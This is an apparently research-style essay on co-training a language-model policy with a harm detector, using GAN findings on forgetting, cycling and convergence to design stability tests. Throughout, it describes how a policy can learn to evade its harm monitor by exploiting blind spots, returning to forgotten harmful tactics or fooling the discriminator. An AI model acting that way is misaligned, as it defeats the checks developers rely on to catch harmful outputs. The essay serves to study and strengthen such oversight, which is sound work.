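One important difference between a harm detector and a GAN discriminator is that the detector's correct scores don't depend on the model it is trained against. The detector scores an output by what it would do, so a dangerous plan should get the same score whichever policy produced it, even after the policy stops producing it. A discriminator scores how likely a sample is to have come from the real data rather than the generator, so the correct score for a given image changes with the generator. If an image makes up 1% of the real data, its correct score is 100% while the generator never produces it, 50% when it makes up 1% of the generator's output, and 25% when it makes up 3%.

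In the toy game, y starts falling soon after step 16 because the policy is using the tactic less than normal. Correct labels wouldn't make y fall, because the stored examples of the tactic are still harmful and its absence from new outputs isn't evidence that it is safe. If y stayed at 1.08, the policy would keep avoiding the tactic and the circle would end after a quarter turn.

A detector with perfect memory, enough capacity and correct labels therefore has a fixed target, and each round of training can bring it closer to that target. Real detectors can forget what they learned, lack capacity and be trained on wrong labels.

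### How the cycling returns

**Finite memory.** *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates forgetting with real data that form eight clusters. The generator first puts all its samples near one cluster. The discriminator learns to reject them, so the generator moves to another cluster, and the discriminator learns to reject those samples too. Eventually the generator returns to the first cluster, because the discriminator has forgotten how to recognize the fakes there. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) also attributes the problem to forgetting, which it explains by the discriminator's lack of access at each step to samples from earlier generators.

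Even if developers store every old example, the harmful share of a detector's training data shrinks once the policy stops causing harm, as Lipton and colleagues point out. If the first round yields 1,000 harmful outputs among 10,000, and every later round adds 10,000 harmless ones, harmful outputs make up 10% of the stored data at first, 1% after ten rounds and 0.1% after a hundred. The intrinsic-fear method avoids this by using separate buffers to fix the share of dangerous examples in each batch.

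A detector with limited capacity might be able to recognize only one of two kinds of harm, A and B, at a time. It learns whichever kind has more examples in its training data and keeps its current choice when they are tied. The policy always produces the kind that the detector misses, which adds 100 labeled examples of that kind per round. If the policy starts with A, it produces B in rounds 2 and 3, A in rounds 4 and 5, B in rounds 6 and 7, and so on. The detector misses all the harm in every round, even though every label is correct and the developer never discards one.

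If the developer labels outputs by their source instead of checking each one for harm, the detector's training target changes as the policy changes. Suppose a detector is trained to treat trusted human-written plans as harmless and all the policy's plans as harmful. The harm score that best fits these labels for a sound welding method then depends on how often the policy uses that method. As the policy adopts the method, the score rises and the penalty drives the policy away from it. The score then falls, and the policy can return to the method.

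Treating unlabeled policy outputs as harmless causes a different problem, because the penalty for a harmful tactic then shrinks as the policy uses it more. Suppose that half the training data is stored harmful examples, 2% of which use a dangerous tactic, and the other half is the policy's recent, unchecked outputs. By the same formula as for GANs, an optimal detector would give the tactic a harm score of 99% if the policy uses it in 0.02% of its outputs, 50% if it uses it in 2%, and 9% if it uses it in 20%.

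### Other ways joint training breaks down

Training can also fail without cycling if the policy changes too quickly. The detector is then always judging unfamiliar outputs, and the policy learns from the detector's errors. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) warn in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* that if the generator changes too fast, it keeps driving the discriminator into new regions before using what the discriminator learned in the old ones.

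A detector that is far ahead of the policy can also leave the policy with little to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that early in training, the discriminator rejects generated samples so confidently that the generator learns almost nothing. If D is the probability the discriminator gives that a sample is real, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score is −D, so when D is 0.001, the training signal is a thousandth of its maximum size. They fixed this by training the generator to raise log D instead, whose slope is 1 − D, or 0.999.

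Language-model policies usually learn by comparing the rewards of sampled outputs, so a penalty can't guide them if it is the same for every sample. For example, if a policy writes eight answers to a prompt and the detector gives all of them a harm score of 0.999, the penalty doesn't favor any answer over another. This happens most easily on prompts where nearly everything the policy writes is harmful, which are also the prompts where it most needs guidance.

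The policy's outputs may also become less varied. Goodfellow and colleagues caution that a generator trained too long without updating the discriminator can map many different inputs to the same output, a failure now called mode collapse. A policy could similarly settle on a few templates that the detector scores as safe. Its work would become less useful, and the developer would pay to label near-copies that add little to the detector's training.

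Finally, each detector update changes the reward abruptly. In the example with 100 kinds of harm, the missed kind made up 69% of outputs under the strongest limited optimization. When the detector learns to flag that kind, the average reward drops from about 1.3 to −5.6, even though the policy's behavior hasn't changed. A training method that compares each reward with a running estimate of the average would still be using the old estimate of about 1.3. Ordinary work earns 1.0, so training would slightly discourage it until the estimate fell.

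### Remedies and their costs

A replay buffer counters forgetting but takes space from new examples. Liang and colleagues describe an earlier method that fills half of each discriminator batch with old generated samples, which halves the number of current ones. They preferred to store no samples and instead discourage changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, by adding

(c/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

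to the discriminator's loss. Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its earlier value, Fᵢ estimates how important it was, and c sets the strength of the protection. This improved generated images and text at little computational cost. However, it can lock in a poor early discriminator, and as the terms pile up they can stop it from learning anything new. Liang and colleagues therefore give older terms less weight, which lets some forgetting back in. Harm detectors have less need of this method, because storing a labeled output costs far less than labeling it.

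Taking several detector steps for each policy step helps the detector keep up with the policy. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for this in their algorithm but used a single step, which takes the least computation. They warn that training the discriminator to completion each time would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. Overfitting is likely to be worse for a harm detector, since extra steps on the same few hundred labels add no information about harm.

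Separate learning rates can have a similar effect by making the policy change more slowly, but training then takes longer. Finding the right ratio takes experimentation. Heusel and colleagues note that a learning rate doesn't directly determine how much one network disturbs the other, so the discriminator may have enough time to adapt even when the generator has the higher rate.

Some systems use the log-odds of the detector's score as the reward, which avoids the flat regions near 0 and 1 but can produce very large values. A score of 99.9% becomes 6.9, and 99.999% becomes 11.5. Clipping the reward at 5 prevents such values from dominating an update, but it gives every score above 99.3% the same reward, making the reward flat again in that range.

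Phasing in the penalty gradually, as Lipton and colleagues did, leaves the policy underpenalized at first. Suppose harmful outputs earn 0.5 more than ordinary ones, and the penalty weight λ rises evenly from 0 to 10 over 1,000 steps. Training then favors even harmful outputs that the detector scores at 1 until step 50, and those it scores at 0.1 until step 500. A developer could also phase in each new detector by slowly shifting the penalty from the old detector's score to the new one's. This would make the jumps in reward smaller, but the policy could exploit the old detector's known blind spots for longer.

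Retraining the detector from scratch, as Bukharin and colleagues did with their reward models, prevents a bad early version from constraining later ones. It takes more computation than continuing to train the previous detector. The new detector may also differ more from the old one, which makes the jumps in reward larger and could cause it to miss harms that the old one caught.

Limiting policy drift gives the detector fewer new behaviors to learn, but it also restricts useful changes. The limit's effect over many rounds depends on which policy the developer measures drift from. Under the formula for limited optimization, an undetected tactic that earns 0.5 more reward than ordinary work becomes e^(0.5/β) times as common relative to ordinary work, or 1.65 times with β = 1. If the developer measures drift from the previous round's policy, the factors multiply, and the tactic's relative frequency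 grows 148-fold in ten rounds. Measuring from the original policy keeps the factor at 1.65 however many rounds there are, as long as the reward stays the same.

Averaging is one of two further remedies that act directly on the circling. Gidel and colleagues show that in the xy game with alternating steps, the average of all the positions so far approaches the equilibrium even though the players never do. In the example with harms A and B, the developer could keep one detector for each kind and base the penalty on their average score. Both kinds would then score 50%, so a harmful output would earn 1.5 − 5 = −3.5 and ordinary work would be the best choice. But the developer would have to run both detectors, and the penalty would include false alarms from each.

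In the other remedy, extrapolation, each player calculates where both would be after an ordinary step, then updates its original position using the gradient at that point. With η = 0.1, this shrinks the distance from equilibrium to about 61% of its starting value in 100 steps, whereas simultaneous steps increase it to 164%. Extrapolation normally needs two gradient calculations per update, although Gidel and colleagues propose a version that reuses an earlier one. These percentages assume exact gradients. For noisy gradients, *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* scales the look-ahead and update steps differently, and proves that this method converges in games like this one.

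### A reward learned alongside a reasoning policy

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) combines most of these remedies in a language-model system. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behavior. In this system, a discriminator learns to distinguish good reasoning from bad, the policy trains on the discriminator's scores, and both keep updating together. The discriminator scores reasoning quality rather than harm, but the training loop is close to co-training.

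The discriminator trains alone for 250 steps, then jointly with the policy for 400 steps, with three discriminator updates per policy update. Its initial learning rate is twice the policy's. A replay buffer holds the 50 most recent batches, so the policy's older mistakes eventually drop out. The system also clips the rewards and limits policy drift.

Even with these measures, stability depended on how finely the discriminator scored the reasoning. These are the shares of grade-school math problems that three policies solved:

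| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert examples | 70.1% | 66.6% | 76.6% |
| One score at the end | 85.8% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| A score every 15 tokens | 78.8% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| A score for every token | 38.4% | 64.6% | 89.6% |

Scoring every token gives the policy more detailed feedback, but Fanconi and colleagues think it also amplifies the discriminator's mistakes. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems did not. They also warn that a fall in the discriminator's accuracy toward 50% is a good sign only if the policy's answers are improving. Otherwise, the policy may have learned to fool the discriminator.

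Their ablations give little evidence about which stabilizing measure matters. Changing the clipping range moved accuracy between 52% and 58% with no clear pattern, and removing clipping gave 58%. Sampling 4, 8 or 16 answers per prompt gave 53%, 58% and 57%. They don't report results without the replay buffer or with a different number of discriminator updates.

The labels made a much larger difference. Fanconi and colleagues label a policy's reasoning as good if its final answer matches the expert's. Accuracy was 56% with this rule and 31% without it. They introduced the rule because a discriminator that treats all expert reasoning as good and all policy reasoning as bad tends to learn differences in style. This supports the concern about labeling outputs by source, and suggests that better labels may help joint training more than clipping.

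The reported scores could also fail to reflect late failures, because the researchers tested the saved version of each policy that did best on validation problems. A run that collapsed after that version was saved would still get a good score. A developer of a harm detector can select versions the same way, but only with an independent measure of harm.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Heusel and colleagues proved that GAN training with separate learning rates converges to a local equilibrium, where neither network can improve by a small change of its own. They assume that:

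- the gradients change smoothly as the parameters change, which rules out networks built from ReLUs, a very common component with a sharp corner;
- both learning rates shrink over time at suitable speeds, and the generator's becomes negligible compared with the discriminator's;
- the random errors in the gradients average out to zero and have bounded variance;
- for any fixed generator, the discriminator settles at a local optimum that moves smoothly as the generator changes, and the generator in turn settles when the discriminator stays at that optimum;
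- the parameters of both networks stay bounded.

If both networks learn at the same speed, the available proof shows only that training keeps returning to some region around the solution, and that region can be very large.

The theorem doesn't require the two networks to have opposite goals, so it could in principle apply to a policy and a harm detector. The fourth assumption is the hardest to justify, because a policy that jumps to a new blind spot may require a very different detector rather than a slightly adjusted one. Developers also don't usually let the policy's learning rate become negligible compared with the detector's.

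*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) gives a simple case that violates this assumption. All the real data are at zero, the generator produces a single number, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a single weight. Updating the two simultaneously always moves them away from the equilibrium, and alternating the updates makes them circle it. Separate learning rates didn't help, because no best discriminator exists unless the generator is already at zero.

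Adding a penalty on steep discriminator scores makes training converge in this case. In the xy game, this is equivalent to pulling y toward zero at every step. With η = 0.1 and a pull of strength 1, the distance from equilibrium falls below 1% of its starting value in 100 steps.

Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with the penalty also converges for more general GANs if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and stricter conditions hold. The generator must be able to reproduce the real data exactly, and at equilibrium the discriminator's output must be constant near those data. The loss must have a suitable curvature, the sets of equivalent solutions must be smooth, the discriminator must be able to detect any small departure from the real data, and the learning rates must be small. In their experiments, the penalty allowed stable training on large image datasets where unpenalized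 training soon collapsed.

This remedy carries over poorly to harm detectors. It stabilizes a GAN by pushing the discriminator toward scoring all samples equally, but a harm detector has to keep scoring dangerous outputs higher than safe ones. If y is the weight on a truly harmful tactic, pulling it to zero removes the penalty for using that tactic. A mild version might still smooth out erratic scores, but the proof wouldn't apply.

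Convergence wouldn't establish safety either, since training could settle at a point where the policy exploits a blind spot that the oracle shares.

### What a stability test would record

The developer should save the policy and the detector after every round and run each saved detector on the harmful outputs of each saved policy. With invented miss rates, a cycle would look like this:

| Detector | Harm from round 1 | Harm from round 2 | Harm from round 3 |
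|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 5% | 80% | 8% |
| After round 2 | 70% | 5% | 75% |

The newest detector misses most of the round-3 policy's harm, but the older one would have caught 92% of it. The policy has returned to an old tactic that the newest detector no longer detects. If both detectors had missed most of the harm, the policy would have found a new blind spot, and a larger replay buffer wouldn't help.

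To measure reward jumps, the developer can score a fixed set of outputs just before and after each detector update. The average change shows how much scores shifted overall, and the change in ranking shows how much the policy has to relearn. During policy training, the developer should also record how often all the sampled answers to a prompt get nearly the same harm score, how varied the policy's outputs are, and how far the policy has moved from both its previous-round version and the original model.

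The test has to last longer than a cycle. In the toy game, the policy's use of the tactic falls steadily for more than 30 steps before it starts to rise again, so a developer who stopped at step 30 would conclude that training had suppressed the tactic. Measurements also have to be frequent. With alternating steps, the policy circles without spiraling outward, so a developer who checked only once per circle would find it in nearly the same place each time and mistake constant movement for stability.

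The developer should report the final policy from every run as well as the best one, and do enough runs to see an occasional collapse. If one run in five collapses, the chance of seeing no collapse is about 51% with three runs and about 11% with ten.
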